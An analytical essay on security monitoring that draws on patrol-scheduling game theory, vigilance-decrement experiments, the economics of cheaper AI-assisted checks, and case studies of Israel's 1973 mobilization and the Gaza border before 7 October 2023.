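*Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (Lin, 2020) shows how to eliminate this advantage. In the example, the defender would toss a coin every 30 minutes and send a guard if it came up heads. Every attack would then have a 50% chance of meeting a guard, no matter when it began, how long the attacker had watched, or whether the guards were hidden.

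The defender should not make the patrols completely random, however. If guards still averaged one an hour but were equally likely to pass at any moment, some attacks would meet two or three guards and others none. Because a second guard adds nothing once the first has noticed the attack, the chance of detection would fall to 39%. The best schedule makes the number of guards per attack as even as possible and uses randomness only to keep the attacker from predicting which attacks will meet a guard. If checks were cheap enough to send a guard every 30 minutes, every attack would meet one and the defender would need no randomness. A predictable schedule is therefore safe if each attack takes at least as long as the gap between checks.

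If the defender makes a fixed number of patrols, an attacker can gain something by counting them. Lin gives the example of 40 patrols in a 12-hour day, a 10-minute attack and an attacker who can hide for about an hour. The day has 72 ten-minute slots, so an attacker who strikes without watching first meets a guard 56% of the time. By Lin's reasoning, the luckiest attacker watches five slots in a row, sees a guard in each, and knows that 35 patrols remain for the other 67 slots. The chance of meeting a guard in the next slot is then 52%, only about three percentage points lower than without watching.

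The gain can be larger when the defender has less freedom. Lin's defender can send out a guard at any time, but a single guard who walks between several sites needs time to return to each. In *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (2019), the attacker can see whether such a guard is at the chosen site. The attacker's best plan is to wait for some time after the guard leaves, and to restart the wait if the guard comes back. Since visible guards are easier to evade in this model, the paper suggests that the real purpose of uniforms is probably to deter attacks, an effect the model leaves out.

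Whether randomness helps also depends on the penalty for being caught. In *Patrol Security Game* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker chooses the place, time and length of the attack. With no penalty, the attacker stays until a guard arrives, so the defender should concentrate on returning to each site quickly. With a high penalty, even a small chance of meeting a guard matters to the attacker, so less predictable patrols become more useful.

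### Detection time and reaction time

In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome hijacked the plane and flew it to Geneva, landing at 6:02 on a Monday morning. He had told ground control about the hijacking, but no Swiss fighter escorted the plane. Farhang and Grossklags recount that the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, during lunch breaks or at weekends. More frequent checks would not have helped, because the defender already knew about the attack and could not act on it.

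A model of time-based security distinguishes three delays that FlipIt leaves out. Protection time is how long an attack takes to succeed, detection time is how long a check takes to reveal it, and reaction time is how long the defender then needs to restore the system. The model also assigns separate costs to checks and resets.

If checks are frequent compared with attacks, the attacker has control after each attack for an average of half the interval between checks, plus the detection and reaction times. Suppose an attack comes every 100 days and takes 2 days to succeed, detection takes 10 days and reaction takes 8. With a check every 30 days, the attacker has control for 15 + 10 + 8 = 33 days out of 100. With a check every 20 days, the attacker has control for 28. The model does not allow shorter intervals in this case, but even with no wait for a check, the attacker would have control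 for 18 days, which the defender can reduce only by detecting and reacting faster.

If checks are rare, the priority shifts to extending the protection time. With a check every 200 days in the same example, the defender has control 26% of the time, and faster detection or reaction would not raise this. Extending the protection time from two days to 12 would raise it to 31%.

This part of the model takes the attacker's pace as fixed, so lowering the cost of a check leads to more frequent checks, unlike in the equilibrium of the inspection game. The best interval between checks is proportional to the square root of the cost of a check. In the example, cutting that cost from 4.5 days of control to two would shorten the best interval from 30 days to 20.

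Farhang and Grossklags looked for real values of the three delays in a public database of security incidents up to 2016. Of 1,795 cases of hacking or malicious software, only 150 had an exact discovery time, and the average was 198 days. Only five had an exact time for the theft of data, the closest available measure of protection time. For reaction time, they had 58 usable records of how long containment took, and the average was about 10 days. They judged the data too sparse for firm conclusions. The discovery times are also measured from the break-in, so they combine the wait for a check with the time the check took, and a defender cannot tell from them which of the two to shorten.

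### What cheaper checking changes

If AI lowers the cost of a check and changes nothing else, the inspection game and FlipIt both predict that attacks will become rarer and that defenders will not check more often. This prediction requires attackers to notice the change. In the first example, an attacker who has not noticed will keep attacking 1% of the time, and a defender whose checks cost 0.1 should check every time against them.

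The prediction also requires constant stakes, but Axelrod's attacker waits for them to rise. If g rises from 10 to 90 for one day, the defender must check 75% of the time that day to deter an attack. Checking at the usual 25% would leave the attacker with an expected gain of 60. The defender can keep checking at the higher rate all year if each check takes few resources, but otherwise must guess when the stakes will rise.

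The cost of a check includes the time of anyone who has to follow it up. Suppose software lowers the cost in the first example from 1 to 0.1. It examines each case for 0.01 and refers 9% of cases to a person, who still costs 1 per case. Making the software free would lower the cost only to 0.09, and any further savings would have to come from referring fewer cases or handling them faster.

Success in reducing attacks also gives people more reason to doubt warnings, because a larger share of them are false. With the earlier detector (99% hit rate, 1% false-alarm rate), half of all warnings are real when 1% of cases are attacks, but only one in 11 is real when cheaper checks have reduced attacks to 0.1%.

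That doubt can undo the deterrence, which depends on the chance that a check leads to effective action. If the software detects 99% of attacks but the staff act in time on only one real warning in five, d is about 20%. This is below the 25% needed for deterrence in the example, so attacking remains profitable even if the software checks every case.

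## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare events

In the inspection game, each check has a fixed chance of catching an attack. A person's chance of catching one falls the longer they keep watch, and is lower when attacks are rare.

### Mackworth's clock

During World War II, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching a radar screen for small blips. According to the National Academies, the operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate the problem for the Royal Air Force.

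Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the laboratory version of the task that Mackworth built. Volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the volunteers had to report each jump. Some watched for two hours without a break.

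Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement. The drop is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

Volunteers who rested for half an hour after their first half hour of watching recovered fully. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that telling people how well they were doing also reduced or eliminated the decline in their performance.

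Reports differ on whether urging people to pay attention helps. Klein and Feltmate report that it had no effect. Shalev describes a telephone message, an hour into the watch, that encouraged volunteers to try harder and sharply improved their performance. Mackworth told other volunteers to be especially watchful while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, and they did no better. The phone call may have helped by interrupting the watch rather than by encouraging the volunteers, but it did both, so the result does not show which one mattered.

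### What changes during a watch

Detection can fall because the observer gets worse at telling targets from harmless events or because they require more evidence before reporting a target. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately. Suppose each event gives the observer an amount of evidence that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless events and 2 for targets. The distance between these averages, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, or d′ (d-prime). The observer reports every event whose evidence exceeds their decision threshold.

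| | d′ | Threshold | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 6.7% |
| Stricter threshold | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Lost sensitivity | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 6.7% |
| Inattentive 28% of the time | 2.0 | 1.5 | 50% | 4.8% |

Hits fall to 50% in all three cases, so only the false-alarm rate can distinguish the causes. The cause matters because a supervisor may be able to correct a strict threshold with new instructions, whereas someone who can no longer tell signals from non-signals needs a rest or a better display. Inattention is easy to mistake for the other two causes. A researcher who assumed constant attention in the last row would calculate that d′ and the threshold were both 1.66, and would wrongly conclude that both had changed.

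Many experiments produce too few false alarms for this method to work. An observer with a d′ of 3.5 and a threshold of 3 has a hit rate of 69% but gives a false alarm for only about one harmless event in 700. If the threshold becomes stricter, hits fall but false alarms can hardly fall further, so the change looks like lost sensitivity.

Researchers have changed their minds more than once about whether observers miss more events over time because they adopt a stricter threshold for reporting them or because they become less sensitive to them. In 1977 the psychologist John Swets concluded from several dozen studies that observers consistently adopted a stricter threshold and that their sensitivity usually did not fall. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them. The average drop was 0.73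 on a standardized scale, though it depended heavily on the task and on how fast events came.

Thomson and colleagues challenged the claim that sensitivity falls during a watch in 2016, using a task in which people looked for words naming four-legged animals. One group also saw decoys, the names of other animals, which drew more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when all the words were scored together, but when only the targets and decoys were scored, it did not change and people's threshold for reporting a target became stricter. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can create an apparent loss of sensitivity, but they consider it unwarranted to rule out real losses in every kind of task.

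*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) proposed a better test but reported no new data. Volunteers watch a stream of images and respond when one stays on the screen slightly longer than the rest. Detection drops within about three minutes, so researchers can repeat the test many times. They can also adjust it to produce more false alarms. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025) used this task with 56 people and found that sensitivity fell and the threshold became stricter. Periods of inattention could produce the same pattern, as the last row of the table shows.

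Varying the strength of the targets can help identify inattention, because an inattentive person misses even obvious ones. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found all three changes: stricter thresholds for reporting a target, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. Other researchers applied it to a large existing data set and found that the apparent loss of sensitivity was actually lapses of attention. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley conclude from such studies that stricter thresholds cause most of the fall in detection.

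A stricter threshold for reporting targets may be a sensible response to experience. Volunteers often practice with frequent targets, then discover during the watch that targets are rare. Craig analyzed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for the idea that people report too many targets at first and gradually match their reports to the true number. A guard with years of experience has already made that adjustment, so the guard's detection rate might start lower than a student's but fall less during a shift.

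### When targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a watch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

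Fleck and Mitroff suggested in 2007 that many misses of rare targets were slips by people who had become used to answering "no." When volunteers could correct their previous answer, rarity had little effect on how often they missed targets. But Van Wert and colleagues found in 2009 that the effect persisted in a harder search of simulated baggage, even when people could correct their answers. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when they were rare, so the effect is not limited to students.

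Simpler tasks show a similar pattern. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both increased as larger disks became more common, as they would if people demanded less evidence for something they expected to see. Skinner and colleagues found that sensitivity was also higher when targets were more common, although they tested only shares from 10% to 20%.

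This effect partly offsets the benefit of cheaper checks in the inspection game, because a human checker becomes less likely to catch each attack as attacks become rarer.

### Why detection falls

One theory holds that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the brain can restore it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) cites studies in which performance declined more when the task was more demanding, and one in which lack of sleep made the decline worse.

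In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) tested the theory with 266 students, who watched for ovals that appeared slightly farther than usual from the center of a screen. After about two minutes, some students rested for 106 seconds, some switched to watching for a particular letter, and the others carried on. Sensitivity then rose in those who rested and fell in the other two groups. Responses slowed by 18 milliseconds after rest, 33 after the letter task and 70 after continuous watching.

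A change of task did not help more than a rest spent looking at a countdown, which may count against boredom as the main cause. But Helton and Russell measured sensitivity with an index, A′, that McCarley and colleagues later showed by simulation can fall when only the threshold has changed. The response times may therefore be the safer evidence.

A rival theory is that performance declines because people have too little to do, so they get bored, their minds wander, and they stop looking. Volunteers do report more unrelated thoughts as a watch goes on, and making a task more varied or engaging has improved performance. The National Academies describe experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline. Although the extra work kept their performance steady, they still missed many signals.

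According to other theories, people keep their capacity for attention but gradually stop using it because some other activity or thought seems more worthwhile. Rewards during a watch can improve performance, which would be hard to explain if that capacity were completely exhausted. The improvement is brief, however, so motivation may not be the whole explanation. One proposed explanation for both facts, based on the brain's energy supply, is that people have a reserve they draw on only when the task seems worth it.

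Each theory suggests a different remedy: rest, more interesting work, or stronger incentives. A moderate workload might satisfy the first two. One study found no decline at a moderate load and a marked decline at low and high loads, but a later experiment did not reproduce this result. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain every case, and expect several causes to operate at once.

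### Judging numbers and symbols

Mackworth's volunteers had to notice a small physical change, whereas a security analyst mostly reads text and numbers. Gyles and colleagues designed a task closer to the analyst's. Every 1.5 seconds, volunteers saw four three-digit numbers that supposedly measured activity on four servers. The numbers averaged 490 in normal conditions and 510 during an attack, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. The volunteers had to press a key if they thought the four numbers together indicated an attack, which was the correct answer in 20% of cases.

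Among the 180 people in the analysis, the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch, a change too small to distinguish from chance. According to the statistical model, the volunteers' inattention rose from 5% to 7% of the time, but they also became better at estimating the average of the numbers, and the two changes partly canceled out. The same laboratory had found clear declines within 12 minutes in visual tasks with the same share of targets, so the short watch alone probably does not explain the result.

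Earlier experiments with symbols gave inconsistent results. In 1984 Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. When the target was any pair that differed by no more than one, detection fell over time. When the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, detection rose over time. Another team tried similarly complex tasks and did not find this improvement.

Gyles and colleagues suspect that some studies that did find a decline were really testing eyesight. In one, people looked for lowercase letters among capitals, and the decline was greater when other letters crowded the display. The classic decrement is therefore weak evidence that an analyst will get worse at reading security alerts over an hour. An analyst may still stop taking the alerts seriously after many false ones, but none of these experiments measured that.

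### Breaks, feedback and test targets

Breaks are the best-supported way to limit the decline in performance, and they can be short. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Helton and Russell told resting students how much time remained, because people who don't know when a break will end may spend it watching for the end. Their results suggest that rotating staff between two screens that both need constant watching will help much less than rotating them between a screen and rest.

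Feedback is harder to provide outside the laboratory. An experimenter knows about every missed target, but a guard may never learn of an intruder who got past. Supervisors can provide feedback by inserting test targets, such as images of weapons in baggage X-rays, and telling the guard immediately whether each response was right. This also makes targets more common.

People who first practice with frequent signals detect more of them even after the signals become rare, according to the National Academies. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped volunteers keep a suitable threshold through later periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback. Several other attempts to correct the threshold failed.

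Using test targets can take a lot of work where real attacks are very rare. If one case in 10,000 is an attack, a supervisor would have to add 100 test cases to every 10,000 real ones to raise the share of targets to 1%. The guard would then face 100 tests for every real attack and might start to assume that anything suspicious was a test. The tests must also resemble real attacks, or the guard will learn to find only the tests.

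People detect more signals when the signals are stronger, last longer (up to about four seconds), or can be seen and heard at the same time. Training can also help. In one experiment, people who had practiced for several hundred trials, until detection became automatic, did not get worse at it during the watch.

### What an attacker could exploit

Most of this evidence comes from short tests of people with little practice and little at stake. Helton and Russell's students had an average age of 20, and 18% of the ovals they saw were targets. Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022), in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, found a decline over 30 minutes in 28 students who had to spot six targets a minute. Targets were also much more frequent in these two studies than in some real guard work, since a border guard may see fewer than six intruders a year.

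Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and judged that none fully met his standards. Most gave people too little practice, and few measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. For signals that did not require the eye to follow movement, he found that detection declined only slightly during the watch, and that essentially all of the decline occurred in about the first 35 minutes.

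The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters force people to keep watching. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that researchers have found similar declines in realistic driving, surveillance and military monitoring tasks. The radar operators who prompted Mackworth's work were trained and faced a real enemy, so training and danger do not always prevent the decline. How much a particular guard's performance will decline is much less certain, partly because the smooth curve in published graphs is an average that few individuals follow.

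An attacker can exploit a lapse only by predicting it or seeing it happen. If a guard is inattentive 7% of the time at unpredictable moments, attackers who cannot see the guard have a 7% chance of striking during a lapse, no matter when they strike. Watching the guard or creating a distraction would improve those odds.

The decline in detection over a shift is more predictable, but an attacker gains little by exploiting it. Suppose a guard detects 85% of intruders at the start of a two-hour watch, and this falls steadily to 75% over the first half hour and stays there. An intruder who arrives at a random time gets past 24% of the time, and one who waits until detection is at its lowest gets past 25% of the time. Timing adds little because detection is already at its lowest for most of the watch. With a fresh guard every half hour, a random intruder would succeed 20% of the time, but one who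 knew the schedule and arrived just before the change would still succeed 25% of the time.

Waiting for months could help an attacker more, because a guard who almost never sees an intruder demands more evidence before reporting one. In the 2005 experiment, making targets rare raised the miss rate by 23 percentage points. But most guards see real attacks in fewer than 1% of cases, so most of that effect may already be present before an attacker starts to wait.

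## Israel's mobilization decisions in 1973

A government that acts on a false warning may have to take tens of thousands of people away from their jobs, whereas a volunteer watching Mackworth's clock lost almost nothing by reporting a jump that never happened. Israel faced this problem in 1973 because reservists made up about 80% of its ground forces. The army needed at least 48 hours to mobilize them, according to *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Bar-Joseph, 2009), and its doctrine required Military Intelligence to give that much warning of a war.

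In 1967 Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria and the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt. Before then, an Egyptian army had to cross the Sinai desert to reach Israel, but afterward it faced Israeli troops directly across the Suez Canal, which was about 200 meters wide. According to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), the Israelis failed to recognize that holding the canal's east bank deprived them of advance warning.

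A call-up could also start a war. Israel had struck first in 1967, so Egypt and Syria might take a mobilization as a sign that Israel was about to strike first again. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, also had a political reason for restraint. Kipnis (2023) reports in *The October 1973 War* that Elazar said in May 1973 he did not want to inflate preparations in a way that served Egypt's political aims.

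### The spring warnings

In November 1972, sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that President Anwar Sadat had ordered Egypt's army to open fire at the end of December. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, told a meeting on 1 December that the chance of an attempt to cross the canal was "close to zero," according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. Prime Minister Golda Meir was less sure, and said two days later that war wasn't logical and shouldn't happen, but that it might. Sadat did not go through with the attack.

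In April 1973 new warnings pointed to war in May. One source was Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat and son-in-law of the previous president, who was working for the Mossad. Zeira told the cabinet on 24 April that an attack in May was unlikely, because Egypt knew it could not win. According to The Jerusalem Post, Meir replied that Israel's neighbors did not always act logically.

The army adopted an alert posture called Blue-White on 16 April, according to *האצת תהליכי בניין הכוח בצה"ל ערב מלחמות* (2011) ("Speeding up force building in the IDF on the eve of wars"). The army ended the posture in August.

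Accounts differ on how much Israel mobilized. In his memoir, *In Search of Identity*, Sadat wrote that someone later asked Defense Minister Moshe Dayan why he had not mobilized in October. Dayan supposedly answered that Sadat had already made him do it twice, at a cost of $10 million each time. Other accounts describe one long alert, during which the army formed new units early and moved equipment but called up few reservists. The $10 million figure comes secondhand from an opponent who enjoyed having tricked Israel. Some of the money paid for lasting improvements, so it was not all wasted when May passed without an attack.

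### Why no war came in May

By early 1973, in the CIA's account, Arab preparations seemed to point to war by April or May. Sadat then apparently held off because he hoped to gain something from a UN Security Council debate and from the American-Soviet summit in June. If so, the spring warnings, much like Oster's warnings to the Dutch, accurately reported a plan that was later postponed.

Kipnis disagrees. He finds no real Egyptian preparations for war in May and believes that Sadat was using the threat of war to press Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to start negotiations. Egypt's commanders planned to be ready only in the autumn. Sadat later described the May scare as part of a deception plan, but after his surprise attack succeeded, he had every reason to say that he had planned it all.

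Soviet pressure may have contributed. At the June summit, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev said he was categorically opposed to a new war, according to Shalom's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*. But at an Israeli General Staff meeting in April, an officer, probably Zeira, had doubted that Soviet opposition would stop Egypt, and Egypt did attack in October.

Blue-White might also have deterred an attack. Kipnis's evidence counts against this because it indicates that Egypt was not preparing to attack at the time. Settling the question would require Egyptian records showing whether Sadat ordered an attack for May and, if so, why he withdrew the order.

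Michael Handel, a scholar of military surprise, used the term "self-negating prophecy" for a warning that prevents what it predicts. Such warnings can make a source look less accurate than it is. Suppose a source gives ten warnings, five of them about real plans, and mobilizing deters four of those five attacks. Only one attack follows, so the source seems to have been right 10% of the time when it was right half the time. If the defender then stops mobilizing, it should expect five attacks from the next ten warnings.

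### Egypt's exercises and deception

During 1973 Egypt's army repeatedly called up reservists, moved troops to the canal and sent them home again. Counts differ, partly because some writers include every call-up and others only the large exercises. The most common figure, which comes from Egyptian accounts, is 22 call-ups before the one for the war.

An analyst who knew only that 22 call-ups had ended peacefully might use a standard rule of thumb to estimate a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4%, that the next one would lead to war. That exceeds the 2% threshold in the earlier cost-loss example. The estimate assumes that each call-up is equally likely to lead to war, although Egypt decided which one would.

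Egypt could not hide its army, but it could influence how Israel interpreted the army's movements. It announced an exercise, Tahrir 41, for 1 to 7 October. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* describes a postwar Israeli military investigation, which found that Egypt and Syria had also supplied a stream of false reports about how much they feared Israel. They knew that Israeli leaders relied heavily on estimates of Arab fear.

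Sadat also told very few people the date of the attack. According to Marwan's report in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, Sadat told two senior councils at the end of September that he would soon break the cease-fire, but not when. He gave his war minister the date on 2 October. According to Kipnis, Sadat and President Hafez al-Assad of Syria had agreed on it as early as 12 September.

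### The last six days

In late September, King Hussein of Jordan warned Meir of war. When Tahrir 41 began on 1 October, Military Intelligence accepted it as an exercise. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command, wrote that it might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the report on.

By 3 October Syria had about 850 tanks deployed forward, up from 250 six months earlier, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two in May. Aryeh Shalev, who headed research at Military Intelligence, again told Meir that the risk of war was low and reminded her that his organization had been right in May.

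Shortly before the war, Zeira told the General Staff that 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in Egypt and Syria and that he did not know why, according to Israel National News. The planes had come to take home the families of Soviet advisers. On 5 October Military Intelligence distributed a long list of signs that both armies were ready to attack, but kept its estimate that war was unlikely. Five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the estimate did not know this.

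That day Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert posture and reinforced both fronts, but he did not call up the reserves. Meir sent a message for Kissinger to pass on to Egypt, Syria and the Soviet Union. As Tsoref, in *Golda Meir’s Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*, describes it, she promised that Israel would not attack but would respond with full force if attacked. Late that evening Marwan met Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, in London. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* gives most of the times for the next day, 6 October:

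- 03:50: Meir's military secretary woke her with Zamir's message that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. Marwan put the chance at 99%.
- 05:40: Elazar asked Dayan to approve an air strike on Egypt and Syria, and Dayan refused, according to Kipnis.
- 08:05: Elazar and Dayan took their disagreements about the strike and the call-up to Meir.
- About 09:00: The call-up began.
- 10:15: Meir promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first.
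- 12:00: The cabinet met, expecting an attack at about 18:00.
- Shortly before 14:00: Egypt and Syria opened fire while the cabinet was still in session.

Elazar wanted a large call-up, by most accounts of four armored divisions, so that Israel could counterattack quickly. Dayan wanted about half that number, enough for defense. Meir sided with Elazar, reasoning that Israel should be in the best possible position if war came. But she sided with Dayan against the air strike, because she expected to need American weapons and did not want the world to blame Israel for starting the war.

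Israel had about ten hours of warning, and about half of it had passed before the call-up began. The first reservists were only reaching their bases when the shooting started. According to Marwan, the attackers deliberately chose Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. But the date may also have helped Israel, since most reservists were at home or in synagogue and the roads were empty. Despite much confusion, Israel got more combat power to the front in less time than its plans required, according to the CIA.

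On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced more than 600 Syrian ones. Israel had about 300 tanks in Sinai, but only three were in their planned positions near the canal, which Bar-Joseph attributes to a series of organizational mistakes. The other crews were up to 100 kilometers from the front, although their division consisted of regular soldiers on the highest alert.

### What the cost-loss rule implies for 5 October

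According to Shmuel Even's *45 שנה למלחמת יום הכיפורים* ("45 years since the Yom Kippur War", 2019), Elazar made his decision on 5 October although he thought war less likely than not. The cost-loss rule could still have justified calling up the reserves if the cost of the call-up, C, was small enough relative to the loss it would prevent, L.

Nobody knows precisely what a call-up cost (C) or how much loss it would have prevented (L). The range used here for C runs from $10 million, the amount in Sadat's story, to $50 million, which allows for a much larger call-up. L is even harder to estimate. Israel lost about 600 soldiers, 300 tanks and 34 aircraft in the first 30 hours, but an earlier call-up would have prevented only some of these losses. If the preventable part was worth between $200 million and $1 billion, the threshold, C/L, lies between 1% and 25%.

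If Elazar's "less likely than not" meant 30%, the rule favored a call-up anywhere in that range. If Zeira's estimate of "lower than low" meant 2%, a call-up was justified only if the preventable loss was more than 50 times the cost of the call-up.

These figures leave out how Egypt and Syria might respond to a call-up. Suppose a call-up costs $20 million (C) and saves Israel $400 million (L) if an attack comes, so it is worthwhile when the chance of attack is above 5%. Now suppose that, when no attack is planned, a call-up has a 1% chance of provoking a war that would cost Israel $4 billion even if it is ready. The threshold rises to about 14%. If a call-up also has a 10% chance of deterring a planned attack, the threshold falls to about 7%. In this example, small chances of starting or preventing a war matter more than the reservists' wages.

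A call-up on 5 October would have left less than the full 48 hours before the attack, but it would still have helped. Reservists called up on the morning of 6 October began reaching the Golan Heights early the next day, less than 24 hours later. At the same pace, the first reservists called up at noon on 5 October would have arrived before the attack.

Elazar also misjudged the loss that mobilizing would prevent. INSS concludes that he and Dayan failed to assess the risk that the regular army would struggle to hold until the reserves arrived. According to Shaul Bronfeld's *הסדיר יבלום* ("The regular army will hold"), the General Staff never systematically studied whether regular tanks and the air force could still stop an attack after August 1970, when Egypt received new air defenses. If, for example, Elazar believed that a call-up costing $20 million would prevent a loss of only $50 million,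 his threshold for mobilizing would have been a 40% chance of war, and keeping the reserves at home would have been reasonable at 30%.

### False alarms or a fixed belief?

Alert fatigue, a weaker or slower response to warnings after many false or trivial ones, is a popular explanation of the failure but was probably not the main cause. If it had been, Military Intelligence should have become more skeptical after the spring. But Zeira had already put the chance of a canal crossing close to zero in December 1972, before Blue-White, and he still thought war unlikely in both April and October 1973.

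His estimates rested on a belief that Israelis later called "the conception." Military Intelligence held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could attack Israel's air bases and missiles that could deter Israeli raids deep inside Egypt. It also assumed that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The Mossad's human sources had supported this belief, according to *המודיעין ושבעה באוקטובר* ("Intelligence and 7 October"), an article in the Israeli military's journal.

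In October 1972, however, Sadat had ordered his army to prepare for a smaller war. The army would cross the canal and take a strip about 10 kilometers deep, where anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side could protect it. This plan did not require the missing weapons, so for a year Military Intelligence relied on a belief about a war that Sadat no longer intended to fight. Avi Shlaim points out in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* that the timing, place and method of the attack all surprised Israel.

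Alert fatigue also doesn't easily explain Elazar's behavior. His army had borne the cost of Blue-White, yet on 5 October he took more precautions than Zeira's estimate called for. Meir, too, had resisted the cry-wolf effect, telling her advisers in April that the government had to know war was possible even though earlier signs had proved false.

Dayan's supposed remark about having mobilized twice is the most direct evidence for the cry-wolf effect. But if he said it, he was explaining a disaster for which many Israelis blamed him. He had also agreed with Zeira's reasoning in December 1972, before either of those mobilizations.

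The quiet spring probably did harm mainly by improving Military Intelligence's reputation. Zeira had predicted that there would be no war in May, and there was none, whether or not his reasons were right. Shalev could cite this success to Meir in October. Handel warned that the more often an intelligence agency proves right, the less its users question it. Egypt's exercises, by contrast, made troop movements at the canal look normal even to analysts who were not tired of warnings.

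In a third explanation, Kipnis argues that Meir and Dayan expected war in the second half of 1973 but had promised Kissinger not to strike first, and that this promise also kept them from approving a full mobilization. In his account, they also feared that visible tension would give Kissinger a reason to press for negotiations, which they did not want before Israel's elections.

This explanation accounts well for the refusal to strike first but is less convincing about the reserves, because Meir approved Elazar's large call-up within hours of Marwan's warning, while the promise to Kissinger was still in force. Kipnis also relies on Meir's televised statement that Israel was not surprised, but when sirens interrupted the cabinet a few hours earlier, she had said, "So they did surprise us, after all."

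The fixed belief best explains the low estimate of the likelihood of war, and politics best explains the decision not to strike first. False alarms probably made leaders less willing to overrule the estimate, but it is impossible to tell how much from one case.

### Can better warning prevent surprise?

Betts had blamed leaders more than analysts for failures of warning, and he developed the argument in his book *Surprise Attack* (1982). He argued that most victims of a surprise attack have some warning but respond too late. Leaders wait for more evidence, worry about provoking the enemy, and remember crises that passed. Each delay may be reasonable, but together the delays can use up the warning time.

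One paradox in Handel's *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977) is that the riskier an attack looks for the attacker, the less the defender expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. Israeli officers thought an Egyptian crossing of the canal would fail against a prepared defense. That confidence was one reason the canal was almost undefended, which made the crossing much easier.

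Ariel Levite replied in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) that many of the warnings leaders supposedly ignored were poor ones. He contrasted Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers learned of a Japanese attack in advance and commanders acted on the warning. Betts answered that such good evidence is rare. Israel's experience supports both views. Meir acted on Marwan's specific warning the same morning, but it came ten hours before the attack instead of 48.

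Studies of surprise also tend to leave out attacks that the defender prevented. Erik Dahl tried to correct for this in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) by comparing failures with successes. He found that defenders succeeded when they had precise warnings about a particular attack and leaders willing to listen. General warnings of danger, which Israel had all year, were seldom enough.

Israel's leaders also lacked the best available estimate on 5 October. Bar-Joseph argues that Military Intelligence had ample information, and that Zeira and his senior staff clung to their belief that war was unlikely until the last moment. Zeira had also chosen not to activate some of Israel's most sensitive listening equipment. If he had told Elazar that five of six senior analysts thought war certain or highly likely, the estimated probability of war would have passed even the 40% threshold for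 mobilizing implied by Elazar's mistaken faith in the regular army.

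## The Gaza border before the attack of 7 October 2023

Attackers led by Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled the Gaza Strip, broke through the border into southern Israel fifty years and a day after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack of 1973. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Israel's leaders had hesitated in 1973 over calling up tens of thousands of reservists, but they never discussed the reserves in 2023, and the precautions they considered the night before the attack were much cheaper.

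### A barrier with few soldiers behind it

The border defense was meant to let a small force guard a long border. A steel fence stood above an underground wall that blocked tunnels. Cameras and other sensors sent images to nearby operations rooms, where observers, most of them young women doing military service, each watched a stretch of the border. Operators could remotely fire machine guns mounted along the fence. Soldiers at nearby bases would deal with anyone who got through.

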